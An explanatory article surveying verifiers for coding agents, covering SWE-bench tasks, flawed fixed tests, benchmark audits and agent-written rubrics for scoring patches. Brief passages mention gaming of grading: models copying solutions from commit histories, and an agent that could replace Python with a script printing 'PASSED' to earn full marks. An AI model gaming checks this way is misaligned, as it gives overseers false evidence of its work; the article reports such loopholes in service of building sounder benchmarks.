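# Agents that write rubrics to score the work of coding agents

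## Why coding agents need verifiers

A coding agent is a large language model with tools for searching a software project, editing its files and running commands. When it receives a bug report, it explores the code and proposes a change. That change then needs to be judged, and researchers call any procedure that scores it a verifier. The standard verifier runs the project's tests. Since January 2026, there has been another option for work on whole repositories. A second agent explores the project and writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria in plain language for that one task. A language model then marks each criterion as met or unmet without running any code. The main argument for this indirect method is that it is hard to get tests running at scale.

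### One task, from issue to verdict

Most research in this area uses a task format from Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), who in *SWE-bench* drew 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from a merged pull request, meaning a change that a developer proposed and the project accepted. The benchmark takes four things from it:

- The issue text, a bug report or feature request that the change resolved. It averages 195 words.
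- A snapshot of the repository just before the change, on average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests.
- The reference patch, which is the developer's own change to the code. It averages 33 lines across 1.7 files.
- The designated tests, from the test files that the developer edited. Some fail on the snapshot and pass once the reference patch is in. Others pass both before and after, and guard against breakage. The median task has one test of the first sort and 51 of the second.

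The agent sees only the issue text and the repository snapshot. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the record of its steps (tool calls, their outputs, the agent's messages) is called a trajectory. The rollout ends in a patch, the set of code changes the agent submits, shown as a diff of added and removed lines. A script then resets the repository to the snapshot, installs it, adds the developer's test files, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every designated test passes, and a test that yields no result counts as a failure.

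Tests can catch mistakes that a hurried reader of the diff might well miss. In one task, the issue reports that Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formats a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had fine-tuned for such tasks, edited the correct function in the correct file, but its patch behaved as if the setting were always on. The reference patch checks the setting first. One of the task's designated tests caught the mistake by generating documentation with the setting off and comparing the result with the expected output.

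The format is still in use, although models have improved since it was introduced. Claude 2, the best performer in 2023, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Researchers now mostly report results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, resolved 59.6% of that subset. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors that extend the format to other programming languages, issues with images and longer tasks.

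### The two jobs of a verifier

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses "verifier" for anything that takes an issue and a proposed patch and returns a score. People want such scores for two purposes.

One use of verifiers is in training. Suppose a calendar library rejects 29 February, and an agent in training attempts the fix four times. Two patches pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, and two fail and earn 0. The training algorithm then makes the decisions behind the passing patches more likely. If all four had failed, every reward would be 0, and an algorithm that compares attempts at the same task, such as GRPO, the usual choice, would learn nothing from them. With finer scores from a verifier, say 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the algorithm could still favor the attempts that came closest, provided the scores are right. Verifiers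 can also filter the trajectories that a model learns to imitate.

The other purpose of a verifier is to choose among an agent's attempts. Suppose a trained agent encounters the same bug in a customer's code and again makes four attempts. The verifier scores them 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the customer receives the second patch. Spending extra computation this way while solving a task is a form of test-time scaling. It helps only if the verifier gives a correct patch the highest score. If a wrong patch scores highest, the customer receives that one, even if the other three are correct.

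### What it takes to run the tests

Tests can do both jobs, but only where they can run. According to Zeng and colleagues, running them requires building a Docker image (a packaged system with the project's software installed), setting the version of every dependency, finding the tests relevant to the issue, and writing scripts that run them and read the results. Someone must repeat this work for each repository, and often for each version of it. Jimenez and colleagues built their environments by hand, one for every release version their tasks used.

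Setting up a repository's environment is awkward to automate because the requirements are rarely all listed in one place, and some appear only when code runs. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a typical chain in which installing a package reveals that a compiler is missing, the compiler turns out to need a system library, and the tests, once they load, need a service, such as a database, that isn't running.

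Requiring projects to build and have runnable tests can rule out most of them. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained agents on bugs planted in real projects. They considered more than 1,000 GitHub repositories and kept 77. A repository stayed only if it built inside Docker and had runnable tests, even though an agent was available to repair broken environments. The team probably discarded some repositories that could have been repaired, since the 77 they kept yielded about 140,000 candidate bugs and gave them little reason to work on difficult cases.

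Building environments at scale costs more than most university groups can afford, though a large company can. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) spent $891,000 on environment construction. They ran 64 machines for about two weeks over some 572,000 pull requests and got 45,320 working environments, which is about one for every 13 pull requests, at roughly $20 each.

The tools are improving. In September 2026 Pan and colleagues tested their own system on 200 Python repositories, chosen because they were not trivial to set up, and it built 81.0% of them. Claude Code, a general coding agent, built 71.5% using the same inexpensive model. This is a low bar, since a repository counted as built if the test runner could merely load and list its tests. The best system reproduced, on average, 59.3% of the expected number of passing tests. The expected numbers came from Claude Code running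 a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, so a team willing to pay could evidently get further. *EnvAgent* (2026) reports similar results on 54 repositories, with its system producing a runnable environment for 67% to 91% of them, depending on the model, compared with 37% to 52% for the baselines.

Environments are getting easier to set up every year, but the lack of suitable tests is a more persistent reason to avoid execution. The decisive tests in *SWE-bench* exist because a developer wrote them alongside the fix, and nobody has done that for an issue that is still open. Such tests are scarce even in well-kept projects. Of the 93,139 pull requests that Jimenez and colleagues collected, 11,407 resolved an issue and also touched test files, and 2,294 of those survived the trial runs. Zeng and colleagues add that many private, corporate and legacy codebases lack a reproducible environment or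 a thorough test suite. Existing tests can also miss faults or reject correct patches.

### The families of verifier

Six kinds of verifier recur in the literature. The first two below run code; the others are execution-free.

- Fixed tests, such as the designated tests of a benchmark. People wrote them in advance, and every patch faces the same ones.
- Generated tests. An agent reads the issue and the repository, writes new tests, and the verifier runs each patch against them. This removes the need for existing tests but not for an environment, and a generated test can itself be wrong.
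- Similarity to a reference patch. The closer a patch is to the reference, the higher its score, so a correct fix by another route does badly. Where no human reference exists, an agent can write a substitute. A related trick, self-consistency, picks the patch that most resembles the other attempts.
- Trained patch classifiers. Developers fine-tune a model on patches or trajectories with known outcomes to answer yes or no. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
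- Direct judges. A general-purpose language model reads the issue and the patch and gives its opinion, with no special training.
- Rubrics. A judge checks the patch against explicit criteria for the task, and the weights of the criteria it meets determine the score.

Some execution-free verifiers still depend on execution for their training data. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on trajectories that they had labelled by running tests, which required executable environments. Direct judges avoid that requirement but have little information to work with. In *Agentic Rubrics*, a short account of their method for a wider audience, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) compare such a judge to a reviewer who reads only the diff and the issue title.

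### Two measures of a verifier

AUC measures how well a verifier separates good patches from bad ones. It is the chance that a random good patch scores above a random bad one. For example, if two good patches score 0.9 and 0.6, and three bad ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, there are six good–bad pairs. The verifier orders five of them correctly, all but the pair scored 0.6 and 0.7, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

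On 500 samples from SWE-bench Verified, Zeng and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.69 to 0.76 for four general models acting as direct judges. Four trained classifiers did worse, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.67, the lowest of which is no better than chance. The team was promoting its own verifier, which scored higher than all eight, but had no obvious reason to favor either of the other two groups.

Best@K measures selection. It is the share of tasks resolved when the verifier picks one patch out of K attempts. Here is an invented case with four tasks and four attempts at each:

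| Task | Attempts that pass | Chance that a random pick passes | Verifier's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 4 | 25% | passes |
| B | 2 of 4 | 50% | fails |
| C | 0 of 4 | 0% | fails |
| D | 4 of 4 | 100% | passes |

The patches the verifier picks resolve two of the four tasks, so Best@4 is 50%. Random picking would resolve about 44% on average. An oracle, which knows the test results and picks a passing patch if there is one, would resolve 75%. A Best@K score means little without these two reference points, because the verifier can't change the result on task C, where every patch fails, or task D, where every patch passes. The gap between random picking and the oracle is wide in real data. With 16 attempts by Qwen3-32B at each task in SWE-bench Verified, Raghavendra and colleagues found that random picking resolved 22.6% of tasks and the oracle 51.4%.

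A verifier can be good at selecting patches but bad as a training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two classifiers that were almost equal at selection, adding 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points to the share of tasks resolved. As a training reward, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. Their AUCs differed by 0.095. Selection depends only on which patch scores highest within a task, while training uses the score of every rollout, including near misses. They also found that the classifier that made training collapse was badly calibrated, meaning that its scores did not match the real odds of success. If patches that score 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, the reward overstates the value of the agent's actions.

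AUC also has a weakness when researchers compute it over all tasks together, as Shum and colleagues did. A verifier can then raise its AUC by scoring attempts at easy tasks higher than attempts at hard ones, which doesn't help it choose among several attempts at the same task.

### Where rubrics came from

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric to educational measurement, where it turns an examiner's unstated sense of quality into criteria that others can apply. Language models created a new need for rubrics because much of what they write has no single correct answer to compare with. The best-known early large-scale example is HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for grading a model's replies.

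Two months later, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the use of rubrics from grading to training. They gave a language model about 20,000 medical questions and as many scientific ones, each with a reference answer, and had it write 7 to 20 weighted criteria per question. A second model judged the trained model's answers against the criteria, and its judgments became the reward. They also pointed out that a pass/fail test is a rubric with a single criterion.

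Training on rubrics gave a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on a judge's plain score from 1 to 10. A better measure of what the rubrics added is the comparison with a judge that gave plain scores but could also see a reference answer. Training on that judge's scores brought the model to 31.7% on a held-out part of HealthBench, against 35.9% with rubrics. Rubrics written without the reference answer brought it to only 32.0%, so nearly all of the advantage depended on the rubric writer seeing that answer. Using the same generic criteria for every question also did poorly.

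Code had less need for rubrics at first because it already had tests. In January 2026, Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied rubrics to code. An open issue has no reference patch to write criteria from, so they had an agent explore the repository and base its criteria on what it found. A judge then scored each patch using only the issue text, the rubric and the patch itself. They ran the trial on SWE-bench Verified because its existing environments and designated tests let them check whether the patches with the highest rubric scores resolved the issues.

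## What fixed test suites miss and wrongly reject

Researchers mostly evaluate rubrics by comparing their scores with the results of the designated tests in SWE-bench Verified. Some of those tests reject correct patches or accept wrong ones, and a rubric that scores such a patch correctly appears to have made a mistake. The comparison is therefore only as useful as the tests are accurate, and interpreting it requires knowing how often they make each kind of error.

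### The case for tests

A test runs the program and checks what it does, so how convincing a patch looks doesn't affect the result. This is how a test caught the faulty Sphinx patch described earlier.

Fixed tests also give the same verdict almost every time. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 1,929 evaluations of patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, three times each with normal computing power and three times with very little. The evaluations came from the archive of an agent that modifies its own code. The verdict varied across the normal runs in only two cases. In another 23 (1.2%), all six runs contradicted the archived verdict. Nine of those involved tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated re-runs could not reach, and seven followed a change to the list of required tests. The tasks covered only three projects, so tests elsewhere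 may be less stable.

A stable verdict can still be wrong, and running the tests again won't reveal the error.

### Correct patches that fail

Developers write tests to check their own change. When a benchmark uses those tests to grade agents that have seen neither the tests nor the change, any detail that appears only in the developer's patch can become a hidden requirement. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) distinguishes narrow tests, which enforce implementation details, from wide tests, which check functionality not described in the issue.

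The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. A user of Pylint, a code checker for Python, wanted its diagram tool to read type hints, so that an argument declared as a string would appear as one in the diagram. The developer's patch added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent whose code produces correct diagrams can still fail, because the test file stops with an import error before it checks them.

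The tests for the coding task sympy-18199 cover problems that the agent isn't told about. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. According to the issue given to the agent, the function misses the root x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other reported problems in the same function, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug in the issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

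Such defects are common in training tasks as well. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training collection in the SWE-bench format. Two language models compared each assertion (a single check within a test) with the issue. For every suspect assertion, agents then wrote alternative patches that followed the issue but differed from the reference in the suspect detail, and ran the tests on them. In 55% of 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected a patch that the auditing models considered a reasonable reading of the issue. The share falls to 48% when counting only verdicts that both models upheld. Two team members who did not know the verdicts checked 45 suspect assertions. In 33 cases, both judged that the issue and the repository left the required detail open, so the models may have flagged slightly too many assertions.

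One of the flawed tasks comes from pandas, a data analysis library. The issue asked for a warning about a feature due for removal without specifying the wording, but the test required the developer's exact sentence. In one training group, all eight attempts added a warning. The two that reproduced the developer's sentence passed and four others failed on the wording alone, so the training algorithm rewarded the model for matching a sentence it had not been shown.

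### Wrong patches that pass

The designated tests come from the files that the developer edited, so a patch can break something elsewhere without failing any of them. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's entire test suite on 877 patches by three coding agents. All the patches had passed the designated tests in SWE-bench Verified. After setting aside flaky tests and tests of coding style, they found that 7.8% of the patches broke something.

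To find faults that no existing test covers, the team built a tool called PatchDiff, which looks for differences in behavior between an agent's patch and the reference patch. It works in three steps:

1. It runs the existing tests and records which functions lead to the changed code.
2. A language model writes new tests for those functions, aiming for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
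3. It runs each promising test 20 times on both patches and discards the test unless one of them passes every time.

PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of the patches. A patch can differ without being wrong, so the team inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behavior in question. From this they estimated that 11% of passing patches are wrong and that these inflate the agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in the abstract). The estimate is probably low, since it counts none of the undecided patches as wrong.

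Rubrics also have trouble when neither the issue nor the repository makes clear how the program should behave, because the agent writing the criteria can only guess what the developer wanted.

One of the wrong patches was for sympy-22714. With automatic evaluation turned off, creating an ordinary point in SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, which also allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates. The reference patch corrected the check itself. Both patches passed because none of the designated tests used an imaginary coordinate with evaluation off.

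Zhang and colleagues found a higher rate in their training tasks, where 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if two models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. The patches came from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and from different tasks, so the figure doesn't contradict the 11% estimate.

### Unstable and coarse verdicts

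A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to flakiness. The re-runs described above suggest that flakiness is less common in benchmarks, but it still occurs. When Ding and colleagues re-ran tasks from the newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro, one task's reference patch crashed in one of three identical runs.

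Even a correct verdict carries little information. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* that two failing patches can satisfy different parts of a task's requirements yet receive the same overall verdict. Counting the tests that pass helps little, because at the median test counts given earlier, an empty patch would pass 51 of 52. The lack of detail matters most in training, on tasks where every attempt fails.

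### OpenAI's two audits

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 the company reported that many flaws remained. It had re-examined the 138 of the 500 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found material problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Narrow tests affected 35.5% of the 138, wide tests 18.8% and other problems 5.1%.

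The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them, and an unfair test is one reason for failing. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those that the model never solved had a test that rejected correct patches, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. OpenAI's audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified, but the overall rate is higher if any of the 362 tasks it did not audit are flawed. The audit is also a poor guide to how common weak tests are, because they make a task easier to pass and so less likely to be selected.

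OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the reference patch or details of the issue text for some tasks, which suggests that they had seen them in training. A model that has seen a task in training can pass a narrow test it would otherwise fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly call for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which Django version had introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

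Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified for purposes other than ranking the strongest models. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues used it to compare copies of one small model trained on different data, and Gerek and colleagues used it to check rubric scores. Contamination matters less for these uses than for ranking the strongest models, but the tests still judge some solutions wrongly.

SWE-bench Pro also contains broken tasks. When *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced the benchmark, with longer tasks that span several files, the best models solved about 23% of them. Within eight months, the top score on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of those public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspect. Agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging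 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of roughly 30% for the whole public set, which leaves out any defects that the filter missed.

The broken tasks had four main kinds of defect: tests that were too strict, task descriptions that left out requirements, tests that covered too little, and descriptions that pointed toward the wrong behavior. The engineers found insufficient tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found them in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

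OpenAI sells coding models and benefits when their failures turn out to be the benchmark's fault. However, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), a team that includes staff at Scale AI, also found extensive problems. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the total, but 228 of the repairs dealt mainly with grading scripts and environments. In 141 tasks, or 19%, the tests depended on something the instructions left out. One of these tasks asked the agent to list the applications on a Mac. The test expected the name "Sample" for an application stored as "Sample.app", but the instructions did not mention dropping the ending. No system had solved the task, but all five systems the engineers tried solved it once they added the missing requirement.

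The new version also grades each patch in a clean container. In the old version, an agent could have replaced Python with a script that printed "PASSED" and earned full marks without changing the project's code.

On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested resolves 87.2%. SWE-bench Pro V2 is more reliable than its predecessor, but scores are now too high for it to rank the best models. It is also less useful for studying verifiers with strong agents, because these agents produce few failed patches for a verifier to catch.

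### What test builders do now

Dan and colleagues corrected instructions to fit the tests, never the reverse, and discarded any task whose tests were at fault. To check a correction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new instructions alone, and that solution had to pass the tests. The review took 23 engineers 404 hours. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes another repair made after release, in which the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, audited its tasks and published the corrected ones as a new version.

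Training takes thousands of tasks, too many to check this way, so builders use agents. In September 2026, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, described a method that needs no issues or existing tests. An agent removes a feature from a working project and writes a task statement asking for it back. The tests come from running the original code and recording the results. Several filters follow:

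- **Unsupported assertions.** An agent reviews every assertion and replaces those that demand more than the task statement does, such as exact wording or a particular internal structure. If a test depends on a private name and no check of behavior can take its place, the task goes.
- **Consistency.** The tests run in six fresh containers. They must fail both times without the feature and pass all four times with the original code restored. This removes many flaky tests.
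- **Leaks.** An agent tries to cheat by searching caches, compiled files and other leftovers for the missing code. The team rejects the task if it succeeds.
- **Wrong verdicts.** A coding agent attempts the task four times, and a reviewing agent compares its solutions with the task statement. A correct solution that fails, or a wrong one that passes, rules the task out.
- **Mixed results.** A strong model makes several attempts, and the task stays only if some pass and some fail.

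The filters left 5,545 tasks. A model trained on them scored 4.6 percentage points higher on DeepSWE, an issue-repair benchmark, than the same model trained on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, the difference was only 0.6 points. The comparison does not show which filter helped. The last filter also changes how hard the tasks are, so better tests may account for only part of the gain.

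Zhang and colleagues better isolated the effect of test quality by keeping the number and difficulty of tasks the same. After training on 512 audited tasks, their model resolved 62.6% of a held-out part of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 60.2% after training on 512 original tasks. On SWE-bench Pro V2, the scores were 56.2% and 53.5%. Replacing tasks the model never solved with ones it sometimes solved brought no such gain. This filter keeps flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, and those supplied about a fifth of the groups the model could learn from.

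Weak tests were harder to fix. The team turned the scripts that had exposed wrong patches into new tests, which caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that the original tests had passed. Training with the new tests made no detectable difference to the model's scores. The benchmarks' own tests also passed such patches, so those scores could hardly have shown an improvement.

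## How an agent writes a rubric for a repository

Better tests help only with issues that someone has written tests for. A rubric agent is a coding agent told to write criteria instead of fixing the bug, and it needs only the issue text and the repository. Raghavendra and colleagues designed the procedure. Gerek and colleagues at the software company Faros AI later revised it so that correct patches would lose fewer points for solving the issue in an unexpected way.

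### From the issue to a list of criteria

Raghavendra and colleagues built their rubric agent on SWE-agent, an existing program that lets a language model search a repository, view and edit files, and run shell commands. In their main experiments the model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reset each repository to its state just before the fix. The agent could read the code and the existing tests, but not the hidden tests used for grading, the reference patch or the git history, where it might have found the solution. It then worked through these steps:

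1. Search for code that bears on the issue and read it.
2. Consider how one might solve the task, and how the project organizes its code, without attempting a solution.
3. Write the rubric to a new file called `rubrics.yaml`. YAML is a plain-text format for structured data.
4. Load the file with a standard parser and correct any errors.
5. Submit. SWE-agent then displays every change the agent has made, and the agent must undo all of them except the rubric file before submitting again.

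The agent has 30 turns and makes one tool call in each. Every five turns, it is reminded how many remain. It must summarize its thinking in a few sentences each turn. The team added this rule because many strong models otherwise return a tool call with no explanation, and they wanted trajectories that a smaller model could learn from. If the agent produces no valid file, every patch for that task scores 0.

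The judge will not see the repository, so each criterion must make sense by itself and name the exact files, functions or strings involved. Each must also state only one property. Criteria should not overlap, and together they should cover everything that matters. The agent gives each criterion a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have).

### The four axes

The agent sorts its criteria into four groups, which Raghavendra and colleagues call axes. The shortened examples below come from a rubric for a Django task. A Django model can declare a default sort order. Queries that group rows ignore this order, but the `ordered` property still reported their results as sorted.

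| Axis | Number of criteria | What they cover | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| File change | 4–8 | Whether the edits are small, local and sufficient | Makes `ordered`, in `django/db/models/query.py`, check whether the query groups rows |
| Spec alignment | 3–6 | Whether the patch does what the issue asks | `ordered` remains true if the user explicitly sorts a grouped query |
| Integrity | 3–6 | Weakened tests, mass renaming, needless dependency changes and other damage | Adds no new methods or properties to the `QuerySet` class |
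| Runtime | 3–6 | Behavior that the code implies, such as errors raised or time taken | Works out `ordered` without contacting the database |

The ranges allow 13 to 26 criteria in total, and this rubric has 22. For the runtime axis, the judge has to infer the code's behavior from the text of the patch, because nobody runs the code.

Some of the criteria could only have come from reading the code. One cites the two lines in another file where Django drops the default sort order. Another requires the patch to stay within lines 1218–1230 of `query.py`, though a correct patch might well change code outside that range.

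### What reading the code adds

Raghavendra and colleagues had the same model write rubrics from the issue text alone to find out what exploration contributes. They give two pairs of criteria for comparison, paraphrased here, one for a SymPy issue about parsing comparisons such as x < 1 and one for a Sphinx issue about the HTML for keyboard shortcuts.

| Project | From the issue alone | After reading the code | How the agent found it |
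|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy | Changes the parser code for relational operators and leaves other operators alone | Adds a `visit_Compare` method to the `EvaluateFalseTransformer` class | Listed the files in the parsing folder, then read about 100 lines of one |
| Sphinx | Changes the file that generates HTML for the `kbd` role | Changes the `KeyboardTransform` class in `transforms.py` | Searched the project for "kbd", then opened the file |

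A judge that sees only the diff can easily check whether a patch adds a method called `visit_Compare`, but it can't easily tell whether the patch changed the right part of the parser. The agent explores the repository once and puts what it finds into the criteria, so the judge can use it for every patch. However, a patch that handles comparisons correctly without adding `visit_Compare` fails the criterion.

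The team then used both kinds of rubric to choose among 16 patches per task, first from Qwen3-32B and then from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a small open model specialized in coding. With the rubrics written without repository access, Best@16 was 4.0 percentage points lower for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points lower for Qwen3-Coder.

Repository access seems to matter less than Raghavendra and colleagues suggest in their account for a wider audience, where they describe it as what makes the method work. With Qwen3-32B, random picking resolved 22.6% of tasks and the full method resolved 40.6%, a gain of 18 points. Rubrics written from the issue alone still gained 14 points. With Qwen3-Coder, they gained 13.2 points, compared with 14.6 for the full method. That difference of 1.4 points is seven tasks out of 500, which could be due to chance.

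Exploring the repository may well matter more outside the benchmark. Sonnet 4.5 was probably trained on much of the benchmark's code, so it could write fairly specific criteria without opening a file. It would not have been trained on a company's private code, so rubrics written for that code from the issue alone could be much vaguer.

### Which models write useful rubrics

Raghavendra and colleagues also compared rubric writers, using the same Qwen3-Coder patches and judge (GPT-5) for each. Picking a patch at random resolves 39.6% of these tasks. The table's last column gives the average score that reference patches received on each model's rubrics.

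| Rubric writer | Best@16 | Valid files | Criteria per task | Score of reference patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 54% | 97.8% | over 20 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 54% | 96.8% | 10 or fewer | 0.81 |
| Code World Model (Meta) | about 45% | 69.4% | about 10 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | about 43% | 74.6% | about 10 | 0.67 |

Claude Opus 4.5 matched the two leaders in Best@16. Qwen3-Coder, which wrote rubrics for its own patches, did about as well as Code World Model. The weaker models gained only three to five points over picking at random, compared with about 14 for the strongest.

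Missing and unparseable files explain part of the gap. Code World Model produced no rubric for 29.8% of tasks, and 18.2% of Qwen3-32B's files did not parse. In these cases all 16 patches score 0, so the choice among them is presumably random. On that assumption, Code World Model's rubrics led to a correct patch on about 47% of the tasks where it wrote one. This is still well below 54%, so most of the gap must come from the criteria.

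Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that strong models do better partly because they write more criteria. On a rubric with 22 items, a patch that meets 18 scores higher than one that meets 15, while the two might score the same on a rubric with five items. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote no more criteria than the weak models did, and fewer than the 13 specified in the instructions, yet its rubrics worked as well as Sonnet 4.5's for choosing patches. The content of the criteria therefore seems to matter more than their number.

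A high score for reference patches also isn't enough to show that a rubric is good. Reference patches averaged 0.84 under GPT-5's rubrics, second only to their average under Opus 4.5's, but GPT-5's rubrics were less effective for selecting patches than those of the three leading models. A rubric full of easy criteria would give high scores to reference patches and to most wrong patches.

### Training a small model to write rubrics

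Using a frontier model to write every rubric is expensive, so Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a smaller model could learn to do it. They recorded 2,000 rubric-writing trajectories by Sonnet 4.5 and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to imitate them. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's output is called distillation.

The comparison model was another copy of Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned as a patch classifier on 4,696 example patches with known test results, about half correct. Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B generated the patches for tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks with working environments.

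The trained rubric writer was substantially better at choosing patches than the classifier, and better than Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning. It also made fewer mistakes with the tools, and the structure of its rubrics came to resemble Sonnet 4.5's.

Some of the rubric writer's advantage over the classifier may come from the judge, however. The classifier judged patches by itself, whereas the team's standard judge for rubrics was GPT-5, a much stronger model. The rubric writer does have a clear practical advantage because its training examples need no test results, so a team could collect them from repositories whose tests it has never managed to run.

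### Criteria that any correct patch can meet

Raghavendra and colleagues wanted rubrics for choosing among patches for the same task. A needlessly strict criterion that every patch fails doesn't change how the patches rank. Gerek and colleagues wanted to measure how much of a task a patch completes, and such a criterion makes those scores too low.

They kept the four axes, the weights and most of the instructions, and used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their agent works in a copy of the repository made without its git history and has up to 50 steps, of which it typically uses 27. The main change is a further set of instructions, which they call the strategy prompt:

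- Criteria must allow for any correct solution. They should not fix a location, a function name or a method of repair unless the issue does.
- The judge must be able to check each criterion from the issue and the diff. The agent should not write that a call "no longer raises" an error, for example, unless something in the code directly implies it.
- A weight of 3 is only for properties that a correct patch could not lack.
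- New tests, documentation and changelog entries get a weight of 1 at most.

The agent did not always keep to its weight limit. One Django issue is a request for a new default permission setting for uploaded files, and the reference patch changes a single line. The agent's rubric gave a weight of 2 to updating the documentation, 2 to updating a test, and 1 to a further documentation item. The reference patch lost 5 of the 21 available points on these three items, so it scored 0.76. It would have scored 0.84 if the agent had kept to the limit.

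Conflicting instructions may be part of the cause. The strategy prompt warns against tying criteria to particular places in the code, but Gerek and colleagues left in an older rule that every criterion must name exact paths and symbols.

### How many criteria to write

Gerek and colleagues also give the agent a target for the number of criteria, N, which rises with the size of the task. They measure size by L, the number of lines that the reference patch adds or removes:

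N = min(60, round(8 + L/12))

The median reference patch in SWE-bench Verified changes 7 lines, so it gets 8 + 7/12 ≈ 8.6, or 9 criteria after rounding. Nine in ten patches change at most 33 lines, and a 33-line patch gets 8 + 33/12 = 10.75, or 11 criteria. For these tasks the target lies between 8 and 11, so the rule makes little difference. The longest patch has 232 lines and gets 27 criteria. The limit of 60 would apply only from about 620 lines.

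The agent may depart from the target number of criteria, and the rubrics it wrote had between 8 and 24, with a median of 10. The median is below the 13 implied by the ranges for each axis, which are also still in the instructions.

Before choosing the rule, the team compared it with two others on the benchmark's 44 Sphinx tasks. They computed an AUC for each task that had both passing and failing patches, and averaged the results. They also judged each reference patch three times and measured how closely the scores agreed.

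| How the target was set | Average number of criteria | Average AUC | Correlation between repeated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 12.3 | 0.754 | 0.825 |
| 8 + 6 ln L | 22.8 | 0.754 | 0.943 |
| 8 + L/12 | 10.4 | 0.751 | 0.962 |

Doubling the number of criteria did not change how well the rubrics separated good patches from bad ones. This is further evidence that length is not why strong models write better rubrics, although it comes from one project with mostly small changes.

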